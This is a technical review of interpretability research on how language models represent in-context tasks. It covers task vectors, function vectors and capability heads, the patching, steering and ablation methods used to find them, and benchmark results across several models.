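# Capability vectors and capability heads: how language models represent what a task demands

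## Tasks, attention heads and vectors: the background

A large language model can often infer a task from a few examples and then perform it on a new input. Researchers have found that part of the information about the task takes a compact form inside the model. A *capability vector* is a list of numbers, read from the model's internal state, that researchers take to summarise what a task or capability demands of the model. Attention heads are small components that move information around inside the model, which has hundreds or thousands of them. A *capability head* is an attention head whose removal damages one capability much more than others. Neither term is settled. Most of the evidence comes from research on task vectors, function vectors and task-specific heads, which overlap with these ideas but don't match them exactly.

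### Learning a task from a prompt

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model continues with "dirty", even though the prompt contains no instruction to give antonyms. This ability to perform a task shown in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), is called *in-context learning*. A prompt with several input-output examples followed by a new input is a *few-shot prompt*. Without the examples, "clean →" is a *zero-shot prompt* and leaves the task open, so a synonym, a French translation or the word in capitals would all be reasonable continuations.

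The examples must therefore change something inside the model, but they may not create a representation of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) point out in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model has access to both the examples and the new word at every layer. It could answer by comparing "clean" with "hot" and "big" each time, without forming a separate summary of the rule. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires examining the intermediate computation.

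### The residual stream and the heads that feed it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. At every token position it then keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which each layer adds its output. A layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, and a small feed-forward network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron). At a given position, the stream after layer $l$ is

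$$h_l = h_{l-1} + m_l + \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_{l,j}$$

where $m_l$ is the MLP's output and $a_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ out of $H$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In the running example the final position is the last arrow, so whatever the model has worked out about antonyms has to affect the vector there.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that each head's output can be treated as a separate term in this sum. The usual code for an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, and adding the results gives the same answer. Researchers can therefore measure, remove or replace a single head's term. The paper studied toy models with at most two layers and no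 MLPs. The sum also holds in full-size models, but the effects of its terms don't simply add up, because later layers respond non-linearly to the total. Removing one head also changes the outputs of many later components.

A head first multiplies the stream $x_i$ at each position $i$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector, $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then mixes the value vectors of the current and earlier positions, $r_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} v_j$, where the attention weight $A_{i,j}$ sets how much of $v_j$ goes into $r_i$. Finally, it multiplies the mixture by another matrix, $W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

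The middle step, attention, is the only one in a layer that moves information between positions, since an MLP works on each position separately. Anything the last arrow receives from "hot → cold" must come through attention heads, so they are the natural place to look for task information. This does not mean that only a few heads are involved, or that a head works out the rule itself. One head might carry something from "cold" to the next arrow, where an MLP might transform it, and a later head might carry the result onwards.

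### Adding, removing and reading activations

An *activation* is any vector that the model computes while producing its answer, such as the residual stream at the last arrow or the output of one head. Researchers in this field often use three kinds of intervention on activations, and one method that doesn't change the model's computation.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run of the model with one recorded in another. For example, one could record the residual stream at the last arrow of the few-shot prompt, run the model on "clean →" alone, and overwrite the stream at the arrow with the recorded vector. If "dirty" becomes much more likely, the patched activation was enough to produce the effect in that setting. This doesn't show that the model normally gets its answer this way, because a patch can also work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

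*Steering* adds a vector to an activation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes this as changing an activation $v$ to $v + m \cdot d$, where $d$ is a direction and $m$ sets the strength. A common way to find $d$ is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an example similar to the running one, in which adding a vector extracted from prompts of the form "hot: cold, fast: slow" makes the model complete "good:" with "bad". Like patching, steering shows the effect of adding something.

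*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and measures the effect on performance. Bair and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set a head's output to zero and count how many answers the model still gets right. A large drop shows that the model needed the head, but not what it needed the head for. Removing a head that only helped the model process the arrows would also hurt performance on the antonym task, so researchers check the effect on unrelated tasks as well. Removal can also improve performance. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports small sets of heads whose removal makes a model better at a task without further training. In the paper's simplified model with two conflicting tasks, removing such heads helped one task and hurt the other.

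The least invasive method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the task from an activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains information about the task. This is a correlation, and the model may not use that information.

Even if a head is needed, readable and repairable, these tests do not together show that it holds the task. Quirke (2026) gives a good reason for this caution in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke zeroed five heads selected for their effect on clock-time arithmetic. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875 nats, which means its probability fell by a factor of about 6.5. The largest drop for any other family of questions was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's original output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Across the question families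 in this model, a probe could tell from the selected heads which family a prompt belonged to with 77–91% accuracy.

Then Quirke patched the leading head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a matching time-subtraction prompt. If the activation represented addition, the patch should have shifted the model towards the sum. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt that required the same computation as its target produced a rise of 1.338. The patch had moved general context between prompts, and nothing specific to addition.

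Quirke ran the full set of controls in about 8 of 15 combinations of model and question family and found no clean transfer of a computation in any of them. The same method did recover known function vectors (a kind of task vector built from head outputs) when the receiving prompt left the task open, so it can detect a portable task signal. But overriding a prompt that already states a different task is harder, and Quirke does not claim that this positive control settles that case.

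### Comparing two vectors

Once a model has yielded one vector for antonyms and another for, say, synonyms, the usual way to compare them is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The calculation involves no intervention on the model, so the result alone is a correlation and does not show what either vector would do if added to the model.

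Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector doesn't seem different merely because it is longer. But length can change a vector's effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering direction that makes a model do four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths it is added at. The four vectors differ only in length, so any two have a cosine of exactly 1. A high cosine therefore doesn't prove that two vectors have the same effect. Hewitt optimised the direction to work this way, so the result doesn't show that vectors averaged from ordinary prompts do the same.

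How similar two vectors are also depends on where in the model one measures them. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for countries with vectors for their cities in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17. After one attention head had projected the same information into the space where it calculates attention, the mean was −0.47. A claim that two tasks have "similar vectors" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which activation, at which layer, the vectors came from.

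### A rule and a capability are different demands

Quirke's time-arithmetic heads also show that the phrase "what a task demands" is ambiguous. It can mean the components a model needs to do any arithmetic, or the information that specifies which calculation to do. Time arithmetic needed those heads, but the activation that Quirke moved did not specify whether to add or subtract.

The examples in the antonym prompt specify one narrow rule for mapping inputs to outputs, which the model has to identify before it can answer. Hendel and colleagues used 18 such rules in their experiments, each with a one-token answer, including giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating French to English, turning singular into plural and naming a country's capital. A single vector could plausibly encode which of many familiar rules applies.

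Arithmetic, reading comprehension and scientific reasoning are broad capabilities. Each covers many different rules and procedures, and researchers measure it by a score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test questions. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, give a formal version. For a model $M$, a capability $\psi$ is a measurable behaviour with a scoring rule $m_\psi$, and it is present when the average score over questions $q$ and prompts $p$ clears a baseline $\tau$:

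$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m_\psi(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

They also require the score to hold under small rewordings. This definition does not refer to the model's internals. They separately test their hypothesis that a capability has a direction in activation space.

Much of the literature switches between the two senses without saying so. Bair and colleagues use both "task" and "capability" to mean behaviour that does not rely solely on factual knowledge or memorisation. This is harmless within one study but matters when combining results from several. A vector that makes a model give antonyms is evidence about how the model represents a rule. It is much weaker evidence that some vector represents arithmetic, where the model must also carry out the calculation once it knows which one to do.

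### What the terms refer to

Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" for a direction in weight space, computed by subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term for an activation, citing a similar motivation. From here on, "task vector" means an activation that a model produces while processing a few-shot prompt and that makes the model do the task when inserted while it processes another prompt. Adding a weight difference changes the model for every later input, whereas inserting an activation affects only that run. The two kinds of vector also have different numbers of entries, so they can't be compared by cosine similarity.

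"Capability vector" has since acquired the same double meaning. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CapVector*, work with models that control robots. They fine-tune one copy of a model in the ordinary way and another with an extra training objective, such as better spatial perception, and define the capability vector as the difference between the two sets of weights, $\gamma = \theta_{\text{ao}} - \theta_{\text{ft}}$. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Viscot-steer*, apply the name to activations. Their models reason about images by first locating the relevant region. To get a vector for that locating skill, they run 1,000 examples with and without the instruction to mark a region, and average the difference in the final token's activation. That amounts to subtracting one mean from another:

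$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{with}}$ is the mean activation over prompts that include the instruction, and $\bar{a}_{\text{without}}$ is the mean over prompts that lack it. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct much the same vector and call it a capability direction. They sometimes contrast a base model with its further-trained version instead of contrasting two prompts.

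The names for heads vary even more, and each reflects the method used to identify the head. Bair and colleagues call a head "task-specific" if removing it badly damages a task and barely affects unrelated ones, and this report uses "capability head" in the same sense. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) uses an importance score to link "cognitive heads" to eight reasoning functions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* describes "lexical task heads", whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task. Any of these labels can make a head seem more specialised than it is. Luger and colleagues looked at a wide range of text and found that a head known for measuring line width also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words.

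No published work appears to define "capability head" and "capability vector" as a pair. *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. They train a probe on every head for each of five capabilities, keep the 16 most accurate heads per capability, and join those heads' activations on few-shot examples into one long vector. They then select training data whose vectors have a high cosine similarity to it. Fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B on this data gave 51.2% on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, against 50.2% for an established gradient-based selection method. However, they choose heads by how accurately a probe can classify their activations, not by how removing the heads affects the model. For most of the capabilities, the probe also learns only to separate right answers from wrong ones on a single dataset, which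 falls short of detecting the capability itself.

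## Reading a task vector from a few-shot prompt

The most direct way to read a task vector is to take the whole residual stream at one position of a few-shot prompt, such as the last arrow of the antonym prompt, without identifying which heads wrote to it. Hendel and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Later researchers have mostly changed what they read at that position and how they insert it back into the model, and some now train the vector instead of reading it.

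### The dummy query

Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about in-context learning. Let $S$ stand for the examples, $x$ for the new input and $T([S, x])$ for the model's answer to the few-shot prompt. The hypothesis is that the computation splits into two parts:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

Here the first $L$ layers, $\mathcal{A}$, condense the examples into a vector $\theta$. The remaining layers, $f$, apply the rule to $x$ using only $\theta$.

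An ordinary run of the model can't test this, because both parts have access to more than the hypothesis allows. The last arrow comes after "clean", so by layer $L$ its state may depend on "clean" as well as on the examples. In the worst case it already contains the answer, "dirty", and patching it into another prompt would only copy the answer across. The layers after $L$, meanwhile, can still attend to "hot → cold". The procedure closes off both routes:

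1. Run the model on the examples followed by a *dummy query*, an input other than the one to be answered, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →".
2. Record the state at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Run the model on "clean →" alone, overwrite the arrow's state at layer $L$ with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "dirty", the answer can't have come from the first run, which never contained "clean". The later layers can't have attended to the examples either, because the second prompt has none. In the paper's experiments, blocking attention to $x$ in the first run instead of using a dummy query worked badly.

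The experimenter has to choose the layer $L$. Little information from the examples has reached the arrow if the layer is too early, but if it is too late, the state may already be turning into the answer to the dummy query ("short"), and few layers remain to process "clean". Hendel and colleagues therefore tried different layers on a separate development set and kept the one with the highest accuracy. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, although the models ranged from 28 to 60 layers.

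### Results on simple rules

Hendel and colleagues tested the 18 rules mentioned earlier on seven open models: LLaMA (7, 13 and 30 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion). For each model, they compared the patched run with an ordinary few-shot run and with a run on "$x$ →" alone. Averaged over tasks, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of the few-shot accuracy. Without the vector or the examples, the models reached only 10–20%.

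Individual results varied considerably around the averages. On antonyms, LLaMA 7B scored 0.74 with the vector, 0.70 with the examples and 0.33 with neither. It presumably got a third right with neither because an adjective followed by an arrow already suggests an opposite. Changing a letter to upper case is a cleaner test, because LLaMA 13B never did it without the vector or examples, and did it 94% of the time with the vector. The vector worked much less well when Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish, where accuracy was 0.76 with examples and only 0.26 with the vector.

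According to the paper, harder tasks may need something more elaborate than a single vector. The models tested are also several generations old, so the 80–90% figure is best read as a result about models from 2023 and earlier.

### Putting the vector and the examples in conflict

The main procedure removes the examples from the second prompt, so it can't show whether a model relies on $\theta$ when examples are present. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and injected the vector of another task that takes the same kind of input.

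| Examples in the prompt | Injected vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no injection | Accuracy on the vector's task, after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the vector. The paper concludes that the model relies mainly on $\theta$ and largely disregards the examples. That seems right for the layers after $L$, but the test favors the vector. Patching erases all the information from the examples that had accumulated at the arrow up to that point, so the examples can influence the answer only if later layers read them again. The test shows that this rereading is usually too weak to restore the original task, at least for these three pairs.

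It also helps explain why Quirke found no such takeover after moving a single head's output between prompts that asked for different calculations. Replacing the whole stream at a position removes the competing signal, whereas replacing one head's output leaves the rest of that signal in place. The tasks and models also differ, so this is only part of the explanation.

### Averages and differences

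Instead of replacing the arrow's state, one can steer it by adding a vector. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both operations as a single update:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Replacement sets $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. Steering sets $\alpha = 1$ and leaves $\lambda$ free.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with the simplest additive version. They took a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts for a task $t$ and averaged the state at the last token:

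$$\bar{h}^t_\ell = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} h_\ell(p)$$

Because the prompts end in different queries, averaging reduces the influence of any one query, much as the dummy query does. When the average for antonyms was added at layer 12, GPT-J produced antonyms in zero-shot prompts with 24.3% accuracy. The average therefore carries some information about the task, but adding it was not an effective way to trigger the task. In a comparison over six tasks at layer 9, adding the average raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to only 9.5%. Todd's function vector, which sums the outputs of selected heads, raised it to 57.5%.

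The average did much better in prompts whose examples had shuffled answers than in zero-shot prompts. It raised accuracy on the shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 79.5%, compared with 90.8% for the function vector. (The six-task figures count only questions that GPT-J gets right when given ten good examples.) This is probably because the average contains everything the few-shot prompts have in common, including information found at the final arrow of any list of pairs. That information matches what is already in a shuffled prompt but doesn't fit a zero-shot prompt, which has no such list.

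Subtracting a second average removes some of this shared material. This is the usual difference of means, now with few-shot prompts as the positive set:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell^{(\text{pos})}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[h_\ell^{(\text{neg})}\right]$$

The positive prompts contain correct demonstrations of the task, and the choice of negative prompts determines what is left in $v$ after the subtraction. Unlike zero-shot negatives, few-shot negatives with incorrect answers also cancel the effect of having a list of examples, which should leave something closer to the rule.

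Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used zero-shot prompts as negatives, with 15 inputs on each side, and added the difference to the final token's state. The tests covered 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. When extraction and testing used the same prompt wording, mean accuracy across models was 0.82–0.98 for past tenses and 0.85–1.00 for plurals, but only 0.03–0.39 for reversing a word's letters. Accuracy at naming a word's category was 0.09 on base Llama and 0.90 on base Gemma, so a failure on one model is weak evidence about the task in general.

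Two features of the design weaken the high scores as evidence of a task representation. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and a range of strengths. Every prompt template also names its task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", so the vector doesn't have to supply the rule by itself. The vectors tended to work better on tasks the model already did well on without them, with correlations of 0.72–0.87. Nadaf reads this as a sign that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. Still, they raised accuracy by an average of 0.25 to 0.41 over the same prompts without a vector.

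Nadaf calls these mean-difference vectors "function vectors", although making them doesn't involve selecting or summing heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) also uses the name for Hendel's vectors. In papers from the last year or two, readers therefore cannot reliably tell from the name alone how a vector was made.

### Training a vector instead of reading one

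Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, dispense with the few-shot prompt. They add a vector $\theta$ to the final token's state at one layer of a zero-shot prompt, freeze the model, and adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to make the right answer $y$ as likely as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; -\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Training changes only the entries of $\theta$. For antonyms, they trained on 240 word pairs and used another 160 to decide when to stop.

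For comparison, they tested Hendel's vector, written as the difference $h_{\text{few}} - h$, where $h$ is the state in the zero-shot prompt and $h_{\text{few}}$ is the state in the few-shot prompt with another query. Adding this difference to $h$ gives $h_{\text{few}}$, which is the same as replacing one state with the other. On Llama-3.1-8B, over seven datasets that included antonyms, capitals and sentiment classification, the learned vector scored 83.5% at layer 16, Hendel's 37.8% and a function vector 37.3%. Eight examples in the prompt gave slightly under 80%.

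Fixing the layer at 16 puts extraction at a disadvantage, because Hendel's method is sensitive to the layer and normally includes a search for the best one. But the learned vector also scored higher at every other layer. When the vectors were moved to the fourth token of the prompt, the learned vector still reached 78.4% after retraining, while both extracted vectors fell below 3%.

The learned vectors show that a single vector at a single position can be enough to match few-shot accuracy on these tasks. So when an extracted vector falls far short, the problem may be how it was extracted rather than how much one vector can hold. Yang and colleagues found a clue to the problem when they also inserted the vectors into few-shot prompts for the same task. Replacing the state with Hendel's vector lowered accuracy to 56.1%, well below what the examples alone achieved. Since the inserted state was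 for the right task, the overwritten state had probably contained something useful about the query. The learned vector, which is added to the state and leaves the query's information in place, raised accuracy to 84.6%.

However, a learned vector is weaker evidence about what the model represents. Gradient descent can find any vector that produces the right answers, and the model may never compute that vector when it learns from examples in a prompt. Training the vector also uses many more labelled examples than a few-shot prompt contains.

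A trained vector can partly encode which words to answer with. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The vector scored 46.2% on RTE, which asks the same sort of question and has the same two answers, "true" and "false", but never more than 1.3% on the other five datasets. Guessing between RTE's two answers would score about 50%, so there is little sign that anything beyond the answer format carried over.

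The learned vectors give some evidence of how later layers use an injected vector. They can be inspected with the *logit lens*, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's own output layer to get a distribution over words. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors trained for an early layer decoded to unrelated words, while vectors trained for a late layer decoded to words related to the task. A linear map fitted from the injected vector to the change it caused in the final state included a rotation that turned the early vectors towards the answer words. This rotation was weaker for vectors injected at later layers.

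Much of $\theta$'s effect seems to pass through the later attention heads. Yang and colleagues multiplied $\theta$ by the value and output matrices of each later head and injected the sum, $\sum W_O W_V \theta$, instead of $\theta$ itself. This recovered much of the gain in accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B and four other models, but not on the remaining three. On all eight models, disabling the 10% of later heads that mattered most to the answer did far more damage than disabling a random 10%.

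### What still holds on newer models

A state copied from the end of a few-shot prompt can still make recent models follow a simple rule, but the 80–90% figure does not hold in general. Da Silva and colleagues ran the broadest test, using models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 11 tasks, mostly translation, along with antonyms, past tenses and capitals. Even with the best layer chosen for each combination of model and task, Hendel's method reached at least half of five-shot accuracy in only 69% of combinations. It reached 90% of that accuracy in 35% of combinations, and all of it in 16%.

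Larger models seem to do better, since all seven with at least 13 billion parameters "worked decently". Models with further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, did worse than their base versions. Accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across layers, so testing a poor layer could lead someone to conclude that a model has no task vector. A comparison of the models' architectures found no clear pattern that would explain the results.

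Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested harder tasks on four more recent models. The results for the two largest, with eight examples for both extraction and ordinary prompting, were as follows (accuracy in per cent):

| Task | Qwen3-8B: zero-shot | Task vector | Few-shot | Llama-3.1-8B: zero-shot | Task vector | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
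| Upper case | 0 | 95 | 100 | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| Translation | 0 | 49 | 69 | 2 | 53 | 71 |
| Reversal | 0 | 9 | 67 | 0 | 6 | 48 |
| Removing duplicates | 0 | 9 | 77 | 0 | 2 | 38 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 59 | 74 | 91 | 38 | 41 | 80 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 19 | 26 | 61 | 28 | 26 | 29 |

The vector recovered nearly all of the examples' benefit for converting to upper case, most of it for translation, and almost none for reversal or removing duplicates. On GSM8K, it recovered nearly half of the benefit for Qwen3-8B but less than a tenth for Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH500, the examples barely helped Llama, so there was little for a vector to recover.

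Xiong and colleagues trace the failures to positions that the method never reads. For any head at any position after the examples, they show that

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u$ is the head's output, $u'$ is what the output would have been if the head couldn't attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that falls on everything else, and $b$ is what it reads from the examples. The equation is exact. It means that the examples can alter the model's computation at every later token, including the tokens of the input and of the answer as the model writes it, while Hendel's patch changes one state at one arrow.

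To measure how much this matters, they averaged $w$ and $b$ over prompts and applied them to zero-shot runs of Qwen3-4B. Applying them only at the fixed tokens around the input, such as an arrow, gave 100% on upper case but 8% on reversal. Applying them at the input and answer tokens as well raised reversal to 39%, close to the 44% the model achieved with examples. So for tasks like reversal, a better vector at the arrow would probably not be enough.

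Text classification falls in between. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) reports average accuracy over eight benchmarks, including news topics and film reviews. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5% without examples, 70.8% with Hendel's vector and 82.7% with 30 examples, so the vector gave a little over a third of the improvement that the examples did.

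They also argue that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a vector has captured what the examples do, and propose comparing the model's full predictions:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{few-shot}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions over answers are identical and grows as they become more different. Two methods with the same accuracy can differ on this measure if one makes the same mistakes as few-shot prompting and the other makes different ones. Across four extraction methods, lower $d$ was associated with higher accuracy.

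To reduce $d$, Kwon and colleagues fit a matrix $W$ that predicts, from the zero-shot state of an input, how the examples would change that state. They add $v = W h(x)$ at the last layer, where it corrects the prediction without triggering further computation. This raised average accuracy to 75.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Because $v$ is different for every input, it isn't a summary of the task in Hendel's sense. Kwon and colleagues call it a "linear task vector" (LTV), while Yang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for "learned task vector".

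Replacing a state can also work at later layers than adding to it. Yanaka and Yamamoto compared Hendel's vectors with function vectors on GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, using only questions that each model answered correctly with ten examples. Both kinds of vector worked for antonyms and for picking out the negating word in a sentence, where accuracy reached about 90% on GPT-J and 80% on Qwen3-4B. Both did much worse, between 0% and 50%, when the model had to identify the part that the negation applies to. The function vectors had their largest effect in the middle layers and Hendel's vectors in the late ones. They suggest that a late addition can't correct what earlier layers have computed, whereas a replacement overwrites it.

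The late-layer success on negating words could simply be copying. The test sentences contained only three such words, "not", "no" and "n't". A late-layer state may already hold the answer to the query it came from, and with so few possible answers, that answer will often be right for the new sentence too. A dummy query prevents this copying only if its answer differs from the one under test.

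## Finding the heads that carry the task by patching

The residual stream at the last arrow contains everything that earlier layers have written there. Copying it into another prompt can show that it holds task information, but not which components supplied that information. To find those components, Todd and colleagues (ICLR 2024) tested each attention head separately, kept the few that did most to restore a task after its examples had been scrambled, and built a vector from those heads alone.

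### Scoring one head at a time

The search starts with heads because nothing else can carry information from "hot → cold" to the last arrow. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues took a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts that the model answered correctly, and averaged each head's output at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the average is

$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

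As with the averaged residual stream, this removes most of what is specific to any one query.

They then made uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →". The words and the layout stay the same, but the examples no longer follow a rule, and "dirty" becomes less likely. To find out whether a given head can bring it back, one runs the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaces that head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measures how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. This rise is the head's *causal indirect effect*:

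$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$, and $:=$ marks the replacement. Shuffled prompts are a more useful baseline than zero-shot prompts. A head that responds only to the presence of a list of pairs should have about the same output whether or not the pairs are correct, so patching it should change little.

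The *average indirect effect* (AIE) is the mean of this quantity over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$ of each task, and then over all tasks $T$:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in T}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}\left[\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\right] \right]$$

The heads with the highest scores form a set $\mathcal{A}$, and the *function vector* for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

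$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues used 100 correct prompts and 25 shuffled ones per task, with ten examples in each prompt. Patching each of GPT-J's 448 heads on every shuffled prompt for 18 tasks takes 201,600 runs.

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, and only the averages differ. This favors heads that help with many tasks. A head that raised the right answer's probability by 0.18 on antonyms and did nothing for the other 17 tasks would score only 0.01, while the best head in GPT-J scored about 0.053. Function-vector heads are therefore not the same as capability heads, which matter mainly to one capability. The score measures the effect of inserting a head's output, so a high score doesn't mean that the model fails without the head.

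### A worked example

Take a toy model with three heads, A, B and C, whose outputs are just two numbers long. The task is antonyms, and there are two prompts, one ending in "clean →" and one in "tall →", each in a correct and a shuffled version. The correct versions give the averages:

| Head | Output on "clean →" | Output on "tall →" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
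| B | (4, −3) | (6, −5) | (5, −4) |
| C | (−1, 2) | (1, 4) | (0, 3) |

The scores come from the shuffled versions of the prompts. Without patching, the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10 after the first prompt and "short" a probability of 0.20 after the second.

| Patched head | "dirty" | Rise | "short" | Rise | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
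| B | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

If we keep the top two heads, A and C, the function vector for antonyms is (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4). Adding (2, 4) to the residual stream at the end of "wet →" should make "dry" more likely. Head B has the largest output of the three but ranks last because its output has almost no effect on the answer.

If we added a second task, such as translation into French, each head's score would be the mean of its antonym and French scores. If A and C still had the highest scores, the French vector would be the sum of their average outputs on French prompts.

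### Accuracy on simple tasks

No single head restored much of a task. The head with the highest AIE raised the right answer's probability by an average of about 5.3 percentage points in GPT-J, 4.7 in Llama 2 7B and 3.7 in Llama 2 70B. Summing the outputs of several heads worked far better. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks stopped improving much after about 10 heads, and Todd and colleagues used that number, which is about 2% of the model's heads. For the larger models they kept roughly the same proportion, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B.

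They built vectors for more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They added each vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Zero-shot | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
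| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

On the 34 other tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The vector had little effect on GPT-J for a few tasks, including synonyms, film-review sentiment and naming an athlete's sport.

These percentages count only questions that the model gets right with ten correct examples, so 57.5% means the vector recovered a bit more than half of what GPT-J could do with examples. This filter probably matters little, because accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks when Todd and colleagues dropped it for GPT-J. They checked only the first token of multi-token answers, which somewhat inflates the scores.

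Adding the vector worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect in the late ones. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector sets off a computation in the layers that follow, because a vector that simply made certain answer words more likely should also work at the last layer. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports the same pattern for vectors taken from a single prompt instead of an average over many. The effect of these vectors peaked about a third of the way through the model and then dropped sharply.

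### Use outside the original prompts

The prompts used to build these vectors all had the same question-and-answer layout, so the vectors might have worked only in that layout. Todd and colleagues tested them in 20 other layouts on GPT-J. Adding the vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0%, with wide variation, compared with 57.5% in the original layout.

They also put the query word into ordinary sentences, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token GPT-J generated. They counted a success if the right word appeared within its first five tokens, or ten for capitals.

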